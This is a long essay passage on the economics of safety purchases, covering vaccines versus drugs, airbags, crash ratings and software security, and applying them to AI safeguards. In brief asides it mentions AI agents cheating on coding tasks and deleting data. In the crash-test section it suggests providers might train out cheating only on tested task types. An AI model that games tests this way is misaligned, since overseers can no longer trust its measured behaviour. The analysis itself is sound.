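The relationship was weaker where unions were stronger, where the company's insurance premiums for injured workers depended more on its own claims, and where it did more business with the government. All three give an outsider some power to make the company pay for injuries sooner. (Later sections take up liability, insurance and government purchasing for AI.)

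### Why companies might do better than individuals

A company has several protections against its employees' mistakes. The person who approves a safeguard is usually not the person who has to install it, so present bias about the work need not affect the decision to buy. Specialist buyers compare many products and can require a trial. A board can ask why a risk in last year's report is missing from this year's. A company that keeps misjudging its purchases also loses money to competitors that judge better.

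These protections work best when mistakes show up quickly, as those from a poor grounding check do. But a company that saves money by not using a sandbox may look better run than its competitors for years. Repeated purchases did not make the manufacturing plants patient either, even though energy bills arrive regularly and are easy to read.

When the buyer and the user are different people, the buyer also may not know whether the product is being used. A gym member knows whether he went, but an executive who approves the purchase of a monitoring tool may never learn that the engineers have muted its alerts.

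### What applies to businesses that buy AI

The estimates of β for effort apply most directly to the people who install and use a safeguard. They suggest moderate procrastination, so it makes sense to sell features that are already on when the model arrives and to schedule the remaining work in advance. They do not justify multiplying a company's invoice by 0.7. For large deployers with easy credit, a better starting point is the evidence on money, which shows little present bias.

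A company may still undervalue later savings because it requires a high return. In the first section's example, the safety feature saves the company an average of $80,000 at the end of the year. At a required return of 50%, the low end for the manufacturing plants, the company would pay $53,333 today, almost exactly the amount we got with the invented β of 0.7. But the two causes lead to different behaviour if the feature is priced at $60,000. A present-biased company refuses to buy it today but agrees now to buy it next year. A company that requires a 50% annual return refuses both offers, so asking it to commit now to buying next year doesn't help.

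Delay also reduces the value of a saving far more for the company that wants a high return. The same $80,000 saving after five years would be worth about $43,000 to the company with a β of 0.7 and about $10,500 to the one that wants 50% a year. Most AI safety features have a small upfront price because AWS and others charge by use, which should make companies more willing to buy them. The high required return would still discourage larger commitments, such as rebuilding a system so that its agents run in a sandbox.

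Demand for AI safeguards will probably follow something like the flood pattern too, because companies learn about rare AI accidents mostly from their own recent experience and from the news. A database of past incidents might change this less than its builders hope, since homeowners followed the pattern even though they had risk maps. A provider could instead offer multi-year contracts soon after a well-known accident, when customers are paying attention, so that the protection outlasts their interest. Nobody seems to have tracked sales of AI safeguards before and after an incident, so this is a prediction from homeowners' behaviour.

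The food-safety result is harder to apply to a company that calculates its expected losses. Such a company will give a harm ten times as large ten times the weight, whatever its managers feel, and a survey about groceries is poor evidence against that. The survey is more relevant to a small deployer whose owner decides by instinct. For publicly listed companies, the profit-target evidence is more useful because it comes from firms and concerns safety directly. It suggests that a safeguard is easiest to cut when the company is just short of its forecast and the effects of the cut will not show until later.

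## Why vaccines earn less than drugs

A company could earn less by preventing harm than by repairing it, even if customers were patient, well informed and willing to pay exactly what protection is worth to them. The economists Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder have argued this for medicines in a series of papers that began in 2003.

Drug companies have long seemed to prefer drugs to vaccines. The journalist Patricia Thomas put worldwide drug sales in 2001 at more than $300 billion and vaccine sales at about $5 billion. Her explanation was that patients take many drugs every day but need a vaccine only occasionally. Kremer and Snyder find this explanation odd, because a forward-looking buyer would pay as much for one injection as for a lifetime of pills that did the same good. Present bias might explain why real buyers don't, but the two economists looked for a gap in earnings that would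 remain without it.

### One hundred people and two products

*Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) gives an example with 100 people. Ninety have a 10% chance of catching a disease, and the other ten are certain to catch it. Avoiding the disease is worth $100 to each person. A company with no competitors can develop either a vaccine or a drug, and either would work perfectly and cost nothing to manufacture.

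The vaccine is worth $10 to a low-risk person and $100 to a high-risk one. At a price of $10, all 100 people buy it and the company earns $1,000. At $100, only the ten high-risk people buy it, and the company again earns $1,000. The drug goes on sale once people know whether they are ill. On average, 19 people fall ill: the ten at high risk and nine of the other 90. Each will pay $100, so the drug earns $1,900.

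Together, the 100 people in this example would pay $1,900 for the vaccine, which is its full value. The company can't collect that much because it doesn't know who is at high risk and has to charge everybody the same price. The drug avoids this problem because a low-risk person has a 10% chance of paying $100, or $10 on average, while a high-risk person is certain to pay $100. Kremer and Snyder (2003), in *Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?*, point out that selling after people get sick is a form of price discrimination, or charging different customers different prices. If all 100 people had the same 19% risk, the company could sell each of them the vaccine for $19 and earn the full $1,900.

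The gap can lead a company to develop the wrong product. If the vaccine costs $1,010 to develop and the drug $1,890, the company would lose $10 on the vaccine and make $10 on the drug, so it develops the drug, which costs society $880 more. If the drug costs $1,910, the company develops neither, although the vaccine would have been worth $890 more than it cost. According to a summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the company would still choose the drug even if it were only 53% effective.

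### When the gap is large

Any difference in risk between buyers creates some gap between drug and vaccine revenue, but the example is an especially bad case. High-risk people value the vaccine ten times as much as the others do, but a price of $10 attracts ten times as many buyers as a price of $100, so both prices bring in the same revenue. Adding 900 people with a 1% risk would raise the drug's revenue to $2,800, because nine of them would fall ill. The vaccine seller could reach them by charging $1, but 1,000 buyers at $1 would still bring in only $1,000. Another 9,000 people with a 0.1% risk would raise the drug's revenue to $3,700 without changing the vaccine's.

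Risks that follow this pattern have a Zipf distribution: each time the risk doubles, the number of people with at least that much risk halves. Kremer and Snyder prove that a version of this distribution, cut off at both ends, is the worst possible one for a vaccine seller. For any other distribution, they give the vaccine's revenue as a share of the drug's:

share = 1 − Z(1 − m)

Z measures how close the distribution of risk is to the worst case. It is 0 if everyone at risk has the same risk and 1 if the distribution matches the worst case exactly. m is the vaccine's revenue in the worst case, as a share of the drug's. It is lower for rarer diseases, falling from 0.29 if 30% of people would catch the disease to 0.21 if 10% would. Very common diseases can't produce a large gap, because almost everyone's risk is high. If more than 74% of people would catch a disease, the vaccine always earns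 at least half as much as the drug.

### HIV, heart attacks and the vaccines that exist

Kremer and Snyder estimated the risk of HIV in the United States from the number of sexual partners people reported in a national health survey. A few people reported far more than the rest, so the distribution of risk is close to the worst case, with a Z of 0.853. Because HIV is rare, m is only 0.136. The formula then gives 0.26, so a vaccine would earn about a quarter as much as a drug. People at higher risk tended to have slightly lower incomes, which brings buyers' valuations closer together. Allowing for this raises the share to about 38%.

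A vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a much more common sexual infection, would earn 55% as much as a drug before adjusting for income. For heart attacks, the figure is 43%, with risk estimated from age, smoking, blood pressure and similar factors. An HPV vaccine went on sale in 2006, while no HIV vaccine existed when Kremer and Snyder wrote. That fits their estimates, but an HIV vaccine may also be harder to make.

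They also tested the theory on 58 infectious diseases that US health authorities track. They could not measure each disease's distribution of risk, so they identified diseases with an obvious high-risk group, such as those that spread through sex or animal contact or mainly affect soldiers or hospital patients. These diseases were 41 percentage points less likely than the others to have a vaccine, but only 5 points less likely to have a drug, and the 5-point difference could easily be chance. If companies had seen too little demand for any medicine against these diseases, drugs should have been scarcer too.

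This is moderately good evidence. The effect on vaccines remained 33 points larger than the effect on drugs after Kremer and Snyder controlled for the type of organism, how common the disease was and whether it mainly affected children. But when they left out sexually transmitted infections, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### How a vaccine shrinks its own market

The 2003 paper gives a second reason, which applies only to diseases that spread. Each person who gets a vaccine protects others, who then have less reason to buy it. To isolate this effect, Kremer and Snyder assume that everyone has the same risk. In their model, the vaccine stops people from catching or passing on the disease, while the drug relieves all the symptoms but leaves patients able to infect others. If λ is the share of the population that was healthy before the vaccine existed, the vaccine seller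 collects only a fraction 1 − √λ of the benefit the vaccine creates, while the drug seller collects all of the drug's benefit.

Suppose λ is 0.81, so that without a vaccine 19 of every 100 newborns eventually catch the disease. As before, a drug at $100 earns $1,900 from them. The vaccine seller earns most by charging $10, and only ten of the 100 buy. The disease then spreads less, and nine of the other 90 catch it. Their risk has fallen from 19% to 10%, so the vaccine is worth only $10 to them. The ten vaccinations prevent ten infections, a benefit worth $1,000, but earn the seller $100. Cutting the price to $5 would attract about five more buyers but reduce revenue to about $74. If 19 people bought the vaccine, the disease would die out and nobody would pay for the vaccine any more.

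Kremer and Snyder call these assumptions extreme, but they expect a similar result whenever a vaccine reduces the spread of a disease more than a drug does. The seller's share of the benefit is smallest for rare diseases. *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* reports that the benefit to other people is largest for moderately infectious diseases, partly because the least infectious die out without a vaccine.

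*Why is There No AIDS Vaccine?* (Kremer and Snyder, 2004) adds that people who expect a cheap generic drug later won't pay much for a vaccine now.

### When the vaccine earns more

In *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux*, Kremer and Snyder (2018) estimated the worldwide market for HIV medicines from data on 158 countries, assuming everyone in a country had the same risk and income. A company charging one price worldwide would earn more from a vaccine than from a drug, collecting 44% of the benefit of ending the harm from HIV rather than 38%. People's willingness to pay for a vaccine depends on both their risk and their income, which partly offset each other because poorer countries tend to have more HIV. An infected person's willingness to pay for a drug depends on income alone. When Kremer and Snyder gave every country the same income, the vaccine seller collected 30% and the drug seller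 100%.

Prevention isn't always less profitable than cure, and sometimes neither is very profitable. The 2018 paper also improves on a 2015 method of estimating how much society could lose. The earlier method considered only the risk that a company develops the wrong product, and it gave a worst-case loss of at least 6% of the total benefit for the worldwide market. But society loses more if nobody develops anything. A company that can collect 38% of a drug's benefit will turn down a project that costs 39%, and if no vaccine is viable either, society loses the remaining 61%. The loss approaches 62% as the cost falls toward 38%, so 62% is the worst case. The actual loss depends on development costs and could be zero.

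A small subsidy can greatly increase the use of a vaccine that already exists. The seller in the first example earns $1,000 at either price. If the government paid the seller an extra $1 for each person vaccinated, it would earn $1,100 at the low price and $1,010 at the high one, so it would choose the low price and everyone would get the vaccine. In the worldwide estimate, a subsidy of $7.70 per person is enough to lower the vaccine's price from $130 to zero. But such a subsidy does little to encourage a company to develop a vaccine, and it lowers the worst-case loss in the vaccine market only from 56% to 54%. Encouraging development would take much larger subsidies, or a commitment, made before the vaccine exists, to buy it.

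### Prevention and repair in the AI market

Kremer and Snyder extended their analysis from medicines to products in general in *Worst-Case Bounds on R&D and Pricing Distortions*. An AI deployer buys a safeguard before it knows whether it will have an incident, but buys repair only after one has happened. Suppose 90 deployers each have a 10% chance that an AI agent will delete important data, and ten others, which let their agents act freely on live systems, are certain to lose some. Each loss costs $100,000. A monitoring tool that prevented every loss would earn at most $1 million at a single price, while a service that recovered all the data could earn $1.9 million.

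These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much the risk of an AI incident varies between deployers. The gap also requires deployers to know their own risk better than the seller does, and they may not with such a new technology. If all 100 deployers thought they had the average risk of 19%, each would pay $19,000 for the tool, and the tool would earn as much as the recovery service.

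Prevention can even earn more than repair if buyers learn only afterwards how bad an incident is. Kremer and Snyder give the example of polio, which causes no symptoms in most people but paralyses a few. Suppose 100 deployers each have a 20% chance of an incident. Of the 20 incidents, 18 cost $10,000 and two cost $100,000. A tool that prevents them is worth $3,800 to each deployer, so it earns $380,000. A recovery service with a single price earns only $200,000, whether it charges all 20 deployers $10,000 or the two worst-hit $100,000. In practice, though, a recovery firm can see the damage and charge more for a bigger job.

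Competition between recovery firms would also lower their prices. Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, can't be undone, so the seller of a safeguard against such a leak doesn't have to compete with recovery firms. But it still can't earn the safeguard's full value if it has to charge every deployer the same price.

The second reason probably matters less for AI, because a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't spread to other chatbots. It could matter for deliberate attacks. If most deployers bought protection against one kind of attack, criminals might give it up, and the remaining deployers would be safe from it without paying.

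AI sellers may also be better placed than vaccine makers to charge by risk. A drug company can't see its customers' sexual behavior, but an AI provider can often see what its customers do with the model. A provider that charges by use, as AWS does for its content filters, collects ten times as much from a deployer that processes ten times as much text. If risk rose in proportion to use, the provider could collect close to the full value of its safeguards. But volume is only a rough guide to risk. An agent that makes ten bank transfers a day may be more dangerous than a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions. Providers also find it harder to judge the risk of customers who insist on zero data retention.

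Large customers often negotiate their prices, which gives a seller another chance to charge riskier deployers more, though those deployers have good reason to play down their risk. Kremer and Snyder consider a different kind of negotiation, in which a government or insurer bargains on behalf of all buyers after the company has developed the product. In the example with 100 people, suppose the company would otherwise sell the vaccine to the ten high-risk people for $100 each. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the company earns $1,450 instead of $1,000, which is still less than it would earn from the drug.

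Providers include most safety work in the price of the model. This protects low-risk deployers that would have refused to pay $100,000 for a separate safeguard, but it may not bring in more money. If the model alone is worth $500,000 to each of the 100 deployers, the provider can charge them all $510,000 for a safer version, and safety still adds only $1 million. The provider could collect more if low-risk deployers valued the model more than high-risk ones did, because this would partly offset the lower value they place on safety, as risk and income partly offset each other in the worldwide market for HIV vaccines. With AI agents the opposite seems more likely, since the deployers that give their agents the most access take the biggest risks and probably also get the most work out of them.

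## How car buyers came to pay for airbags

The amount buyers will pay for prevention can change. Few American car buyers wanted airbags when General Motors (GM) offered them in the 1970s, but by 1994 carmakers were putting them in almost every model, ahead of the legal deadline. Regulation and news of real crashes contributed to this change at different stages.

### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

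Car executives used to say that safety doesn't sell, and their usual evidence was the 1956 Ford. It came standard with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly in a crash. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost an extra $16, or $25 with seat belts. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget for safety. But Chevrolet took an early lead in sales, and within months Ford went back to advertising style and horsepower.

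The sales figures don't show that the safety campaign hurt Ford. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US government, points out that 1956 was a bad year for the whole industry and that Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had just restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own, so the campaign may even have prevented a loss, as some Ford executives believed.

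The options sold well too. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Between 11% and 14% ordered seat belts, and some dealers ran short because Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. Ford sold the belts and padding at cost, though, so their popularity doesn't prove that safety would have been profitable.

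Padding also protects occupants without any effort from them, whereas they have to fasten a belt on every trip. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. In 1981, Arnould and Grabowski's *Auto Safety Regulation* still put belt use at under 20% of occupants. An airbag, like padding, requires no effort after the buyer decides to get it.

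### An option that few people ordered

GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags before it dropped the option in 1976. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, describes a survey in which GM asked 475 buyers of large Oldsmobiles why. About two thirds had some awareness of the option, but only 3% had bought it. Just 1% had a great deal of interest at $300, while about a third did at $100, less than half of what GM expected an airbag to cost. (Albaum's history comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund and which campaigned for airbags. Albaum sat on its board.)

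These buyers may have been reasonable. As late as 1984, the government assumed that airbags alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%. Crash records later showed a 14% cut for drivers, so a buyer who halved the official estimate would have been about right.

The government then bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, taking delivery in 1985. The airbags added about $1,050 to the cost of each car, according to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1985) said she hoped the order would encourage carmakers to offer airbags to everyone and would produce data from real crashes.

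*Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* covers 112 crashes, up to July 1987, in which an airbag inflated in a government-sponsored car or in a police car that had airbags added. In 103 of them the driver had at most a minor injury. By 1989 the number of such crashes had reached 167, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. This was good evidence that airbags were reliable, but it couldn't show how many lives they saved, because most drivers survive a crash without one.

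It did not persuade the public at first either. Ford offered a driver's airbag as an $815 option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz. The insurers' institute expected about 17,500 sales in 1986. By May 1987 Ford had sold 1,453 despite a sales push, and it temporarily cut the price to $295. Dealers disliked the option because they had to special-order each car.

### What the mandate did and what the news did

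In 1984 the government ruled that new cars must protect people in the front seats automatically. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the rule would apply to 10% of each company's cars in the 1987 model year, rising to all of them in 1990. Airbags satisfied the rule, but so did belts that fastened themselves, and most carmakers planned to use the belts because they cost less. In 1987 the government made airbags more attractive by allowing carmakers, until 1993, to install one for the driver alone if the front passenger had an ordinary belt.

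Carmakers sold about 500,000 cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million in 1990. They had planned that increase by the end of 1988 to meet the deadline, so news stories about crashes can't explain much of it. The most famous story came in March 1990, when two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler advertised the crash heavily on television. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, believed that reports of such crashes did more to create demand than any company's marketing.

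Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, give buyers most of the credit for the spread of airbags in new cars. They concluded that carmakers offered airbags because people would pay for them, and that people would pay more as they heard from the media and friends about actual crashes involving airbags. In their view the market worked efficiently, which casts doubt on the value of safety regulation. Albaum replies that without government support airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s, in which case buyers would have had no such crashes to hear about.

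Surveys support the claim that buyers learned. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite polls in which the share of consumers willing to pay $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. By their estimate, a driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, which over ten years lowers the chance of a death in the car by 1 in 5,000. The $500 was worth about $800 in 2010 dollars, so buyers who paid it were spending about $4 million per life saved, ignoring injuries. That is a reasonable price by the standards of US agencies, but fewer than half of consumers were willing to pay it even in 1992.

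Rohlfs and colleagues also compared the prices of used cars from the model years just before and just after each model got airbags. In 1991, a driver's airbag added somewhere between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell every year and was negative by the early 2000s. It could fall even without buyers losing interest, because the keenest buyers set the price when few cars had airbags, and sellers had to find buyers who cared less as airbags became common.

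By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags. Carmakers could still legally install self-fastening belts instead, so demand probably explains part of this. But a 1991 law had set deadlines later in the decade for airbags in every new car, and some carmakers may have started early. Europe had no such rule, so it is a cleaner test of demand. European car magazines began reporting around 1991 that airbags saved lives even among people who wore seat belts, and by 1995 the industry expected to put driver's airbags in 40% to 50% of new cars there. Side airbags later spread in America without a mandate too.

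The mandate put airbags in millions of cars, and crashes in those cars gave buyers a reason to want airbags. In *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation*, Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004) found that airbag costs fell dramatically as output grew and that the mandate had almost no effect on how many cars people bought.

Buyers also heard bad news about airbags. Until 1997, passenger airbags apparently killed more children than they saved. Most of these deaths happened in slow crashes in which the child was in a rear-facing seat or wore no belt. In a survey that year, 26% of people said their opinion of airbags had worsened over the past three years, and 19% said it had improved. Carmakers responded by making airbags less forceful, and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat. By January 2004, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved almost 14,000 people and killed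 133.

### Crash-test ratings

Buyers can't crash-test a car before choosing it, so NHTSA has run a public testing programme since 1979 and the insurers' institute has run one since 1995. In NHTSA's frontal test, a car hits a solid wall at 35 miles per hour while sensors in dummies record the forces on them. NHTSA turns the results into a rating of one to five stars, which appears on the car's window sticker. In the institute's original test, part of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the institute rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The institute has found that drivers of cars rated good are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

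The effect of ratings on sales is hard to measure, because carmakers advertise good ratings and redesign cars that get bad ones. Their effect on design is clearer, but it isn't always what the testers intended. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Many cars did badly, and carmakers strengthened them. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to be rated good. AI providers could respond in the same way to public scores for how often agents cheat, by training out cheating only in the kinds of task that the testers use.

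### Drivers who take more risk

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety equipment may not make roads safer, because protected drivers take more risks. An airbag makes speeding less dangerous for the driver, so the driver may speed more. Peltzman concluded that the car-safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced total road deaths, because more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall offset any lives saved inside cars.

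Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tested this with data on 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Cautious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers offset the extra safety by driving faster.

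The sample is too small to support much confidence in that. Only 32 of its 646 accidents involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a useful reduction in injuries. It also didn't measure how fast anyone drove. Rohlfs and colleagues have better evidence on deaths. They counted deaths per vehicle on the road, not per crash, so their estimate of 20 lives saved per million vehicles allows for any extra risks drivers took. The estimate leaves out pedestrians, who get no protection from a car's airbag and are in more danger if its owner speeds.

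Businesses that use AI may behave like Peltzman's drivers. A business that buys a good monitoring tool may decide that its AI agents can now work on live systems, and end up with as many incidents as before but much more work done. This would help a provider sell the tool, because the buyer can see the extra work. Outsiders would be no safer, and they could be worse off if the business relied on the tool too much.

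### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when its sensors detect a likely collision. The insurers' institute found that cars with this feature and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. Claims for damage to other vehicles fell by only about 14%, because many of them come from other kinds of crash. Insurers therefore have a reason to charge less for these cars, although a damaged sensor adds to the repair bill.

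This time the equipment spread before the mandate. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the institute that they would make automatic braking standard by September 2022, and largely kept the promise. The government adopted a binding rule only in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029, and a carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. In 2026, almost every new American car had automatic braking.

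The rule still matters because it requires better performance. Under the adopted version, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The institute found that early systems reduced pedestrian collisions by about a quarter overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night. Few buyers would notice that weakness, which mainly puts pedestrians at risk rather than the buyers themselves.

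### Which AI harms buyers can learn about

Car buyers could learn that airbags work because crashes are common and the police record them. More than 45,000 people died on American roads in 1989. Researchers also knew which cars had airbags, so they could compare deaths with and without them. Finally, an inflated airbag is visible proof that it did something, and preventive measures rarely leave such proof. AI sellers could copy this last feature. For example, a monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database could show the customer the command it blocked.

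Wrong answers, cheating on coding tasks and accidental deletions are frequent enough for the same kind of learning, if somebody checks for them. Each company sees too few of the less common incidents, so deployers would have to pool their records. Suppose, as in the first section, that a safety feature cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. If about 1,100 similar deployers used the feature and another 1,100 did not, comparing one year of their records would have roughly a four-in-five chance of revealing the difference. The deployers would have to report incidents honestly, and the two groups would have to be alike in other ways, which they may not be if cautious deployers are more likely to buy the feature.

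AI also changes faster than cars did. Buyers could learn a good deal about 1991 cars from crashes in 1990 models, but by the time deployers have a year of records, they may be using a very different AI model. Records of a safeguard that works the same way with every model, such as a sandbox or a spending limit, would stay useful for longer. If attackers adapt to a filter, its past record can also become a poor guide to how well it will work.

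Even thorough records will teach buyers little about safeguards against a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an attack with a weapon that AI helped to design. Testers can still measure how often a classifier blocks dangerous requests, much as crash testers measure the forces on a dummy. But crash testers can also check their ratings against thousands of real deaths, and nobody can do that for a classifier meant to prevent the first such attack.

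## Why software buyers tolerated weak security

Car buyers could learn about airbags from news of real crashes and from official ratings. Software buyers have had less information. They can see a program's features and price, but not how easily a criminal could break into it. For decades they bought programs full of flaws that the makers could have prevented.

### Used cars and insecure programs

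Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, explain this partly with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. The market then unravels in four steps:

1. Sellers know which cars are lemons, but buyers can't tell.
2. Buyers offer no more than the average value, $1,500.
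3. Owners of good cars won't sell for $1,500, so they withdraw them.
4. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to about $1,000.

The good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid $2,000 for a car they knew to be good.

Software vendors choose how secure to make their products, so if buyers can't check security, vendors may never make secure software. Suppose better security would cost a vendor $20 per copy, and buyers would pay $30 extra for it if they could check it. Because they can't, a rival can claim to offer the same security without doing the work. Both products then sell at the same price, and the honest vendor earns $20 less per copy than its rival.

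Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, but software vendors often don't, as Anderson and Moore concede. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. If nobody in Akerlof's town could spot a lemon, the owners of good cars would have no reason to withdraw them, and every car would sell for $1,500. Vendors still wouldn't profit from better security, because they couldn't prove they had improved it. But the remedy would be different, since making sellers disclose what they know helps only if they know something. Otherwise, somebody must first find a way to measure security. AI providers are somewhere in between, as they know some but not all of their models' safety problems.

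Anderson and Moore point out that buyers also rewarded vendors for adding features and being first to market, which made it rational for vendors to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Much of the harm from weak security also fell on people other than the buyer. Around 2000, a typical virus used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. The economist Hal Varian observed that a sensible consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on somebody else.

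### How much a firm should spend on its own protection

Even a firm that knows its risks exactly should spend much less on security than it expects to lose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much less. In their model, v is the probability that an attack would succeed with the firm's present defences. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by what a successful one would cost the firm, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends another z dollars on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). One family of formulas they study is

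S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys and β is the same learning rate as in Tsoy's model. The firm chooses z to make its saving, minus its spending, as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

It stops when one more dollar of security would save exactly one dollar. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount is

z* = [(vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of being attacked this year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a breach would cost $1 million. Then L is $400,000, v is 0.5 and the expected loss is $200,000. If α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the firm should spend $41,421, or about 21% of its expected loss. This lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35% and cuts the expected loss by $58,579. Spending more would lower the probability further, but the expected loss would fall by less than the extra amount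 spent.

For this family of formulas, the most a firm should spend is (β/(β+1))^(β+1) of its expected loss. That limit is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb find the same 37% ceiling for a second family, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1). Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents the figure to executives as a benchmark for their budgets, but a firm in the example that treated this ceiling as a target would overspend by about $32,000.

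In the second family, a firm may be right to spend nothing on its most vulnerable data. With the same L and α, spending is worthwhile only if v is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that, protection costs more than it saves. An AI agent that almost any attacker could trick might be in this position. If so, the deployer should keep it away from valuable data instead of buying a filter. The model leaves this option out because it treats the cost of a breach as fixed.

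The 37% result also depends on being able to buy security a little at a time. If a $150,000 tool would remove the whole $200,000 expected loss and nothing cheaper would help, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 75% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, since a firm that could go bankrupt should pay more than the average loss would justify.

The most important limit is that L counts only the firm's own loss. Suppose the same breach would cost the firm's customers another $1 million. The total expected loss would be $400,000, and the best amount to spend would be $100,000. Spending $41,421 is still best for the firm if it counts only its own loss, but it leaves an attack with a 35% chance of succeeding instead of 25%. A security budget that looks small compared with the harm is therefore weak evidence that the firm is impatient or badly informed.

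### What breaches cost, and who pays

Breaches have often been cheap for the companies that suffer them. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) analysed a database of more than 12,000 incidents. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, which was about as much as it spent on computer security in a year and 0.4% of its annual revenue. A few very expensive incidents raised the average into the millions. Most firms therefore had little reason of their own to spend much more on security.

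The cost seems to have risen since. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that the median loss had grown from $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million. The true median is probably lower, because such estimates depend on incidents whose costs became public, and companies can more easily keep small incidents quiet.

Anderson and Moore cite research that found a company's share price was more likely to fall after a breach if confidential information leaked. An early study of privacy breaches found less conclusive evidence of a fall, followed by a recovery.

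These figures leave out most of what other people lose. A customer whose identity is stolen may spend weeks dealing with banks, and the company that leaked the data doesn't pay for that time. An insecure computer can also help criminals attack strangers, which is why Anderson and Moore compare it to air pollution.

Shifting losses onto customers can make a company careless as well as stingy. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, while British banks could mostly avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, so a large security budget doesn't prove that a system is safe. Anderson and Moore attribute the fraud to bank staff who became lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

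### Whether buyers pay for security they can see

If buyers underpay because they can't judge security, a trustworthy label should raise what they will pay. Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested this for internet-connected household devices in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023). They asked 180 people to make purchase decisions with real consequences and varied five security and privacy features on the device's label. Participants paid significantly more for better practices. They paid the largest premium for storing data without the owner's identity attached and the smallest for adding a second login step to a password, mainly because they found the extra step a nuisance.

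In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for AI with 610 people. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give personal data to an AI system and get a basket worth 35. (Fifty coins were worth a dollar.) The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would cost the participant 30 coins. Some knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. The researchers then asked participants to bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round.

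The average bid was close to 15 coins, the most the label could be worth in money. Participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Among people who knew the chance was 30%, AI users bid 17.3 coins to avoid an expected loss of 9. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for verified safety and even overpay for certainty.

That conclusion is too strong. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so 15 was also the middle of the scale, and people who were unsure may have picked a number near it. Participants also bid about the same in a version with no leak, in which a lottery decided who paid the 30 coins. The bids are therefore clearer evidence that participants disliked losing money than that they valued data security. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the label was perfect and any loss would come within minutes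 and fall on the bidder, whereas few AI safety features have any of these advantages.

The experiment gives better evidence that vagueness deters customers. When participants knew the chance of a leak, about half used the AI, as many as in the lottery version. When they knew only a range for that chance, 56% used it in the lottery version, but 42% did when their answers about risk and money might leak, and 34% did when their age, gender and income might leak. A provider might therefore win customers by publishing a believable failure rate, even if the rate was not especially low.

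A label works only if bad sellers can't get one. Anderson and Moore cite a study that found about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor. A dishonest site has more to gain from buying a certificate than a well-known shop does.

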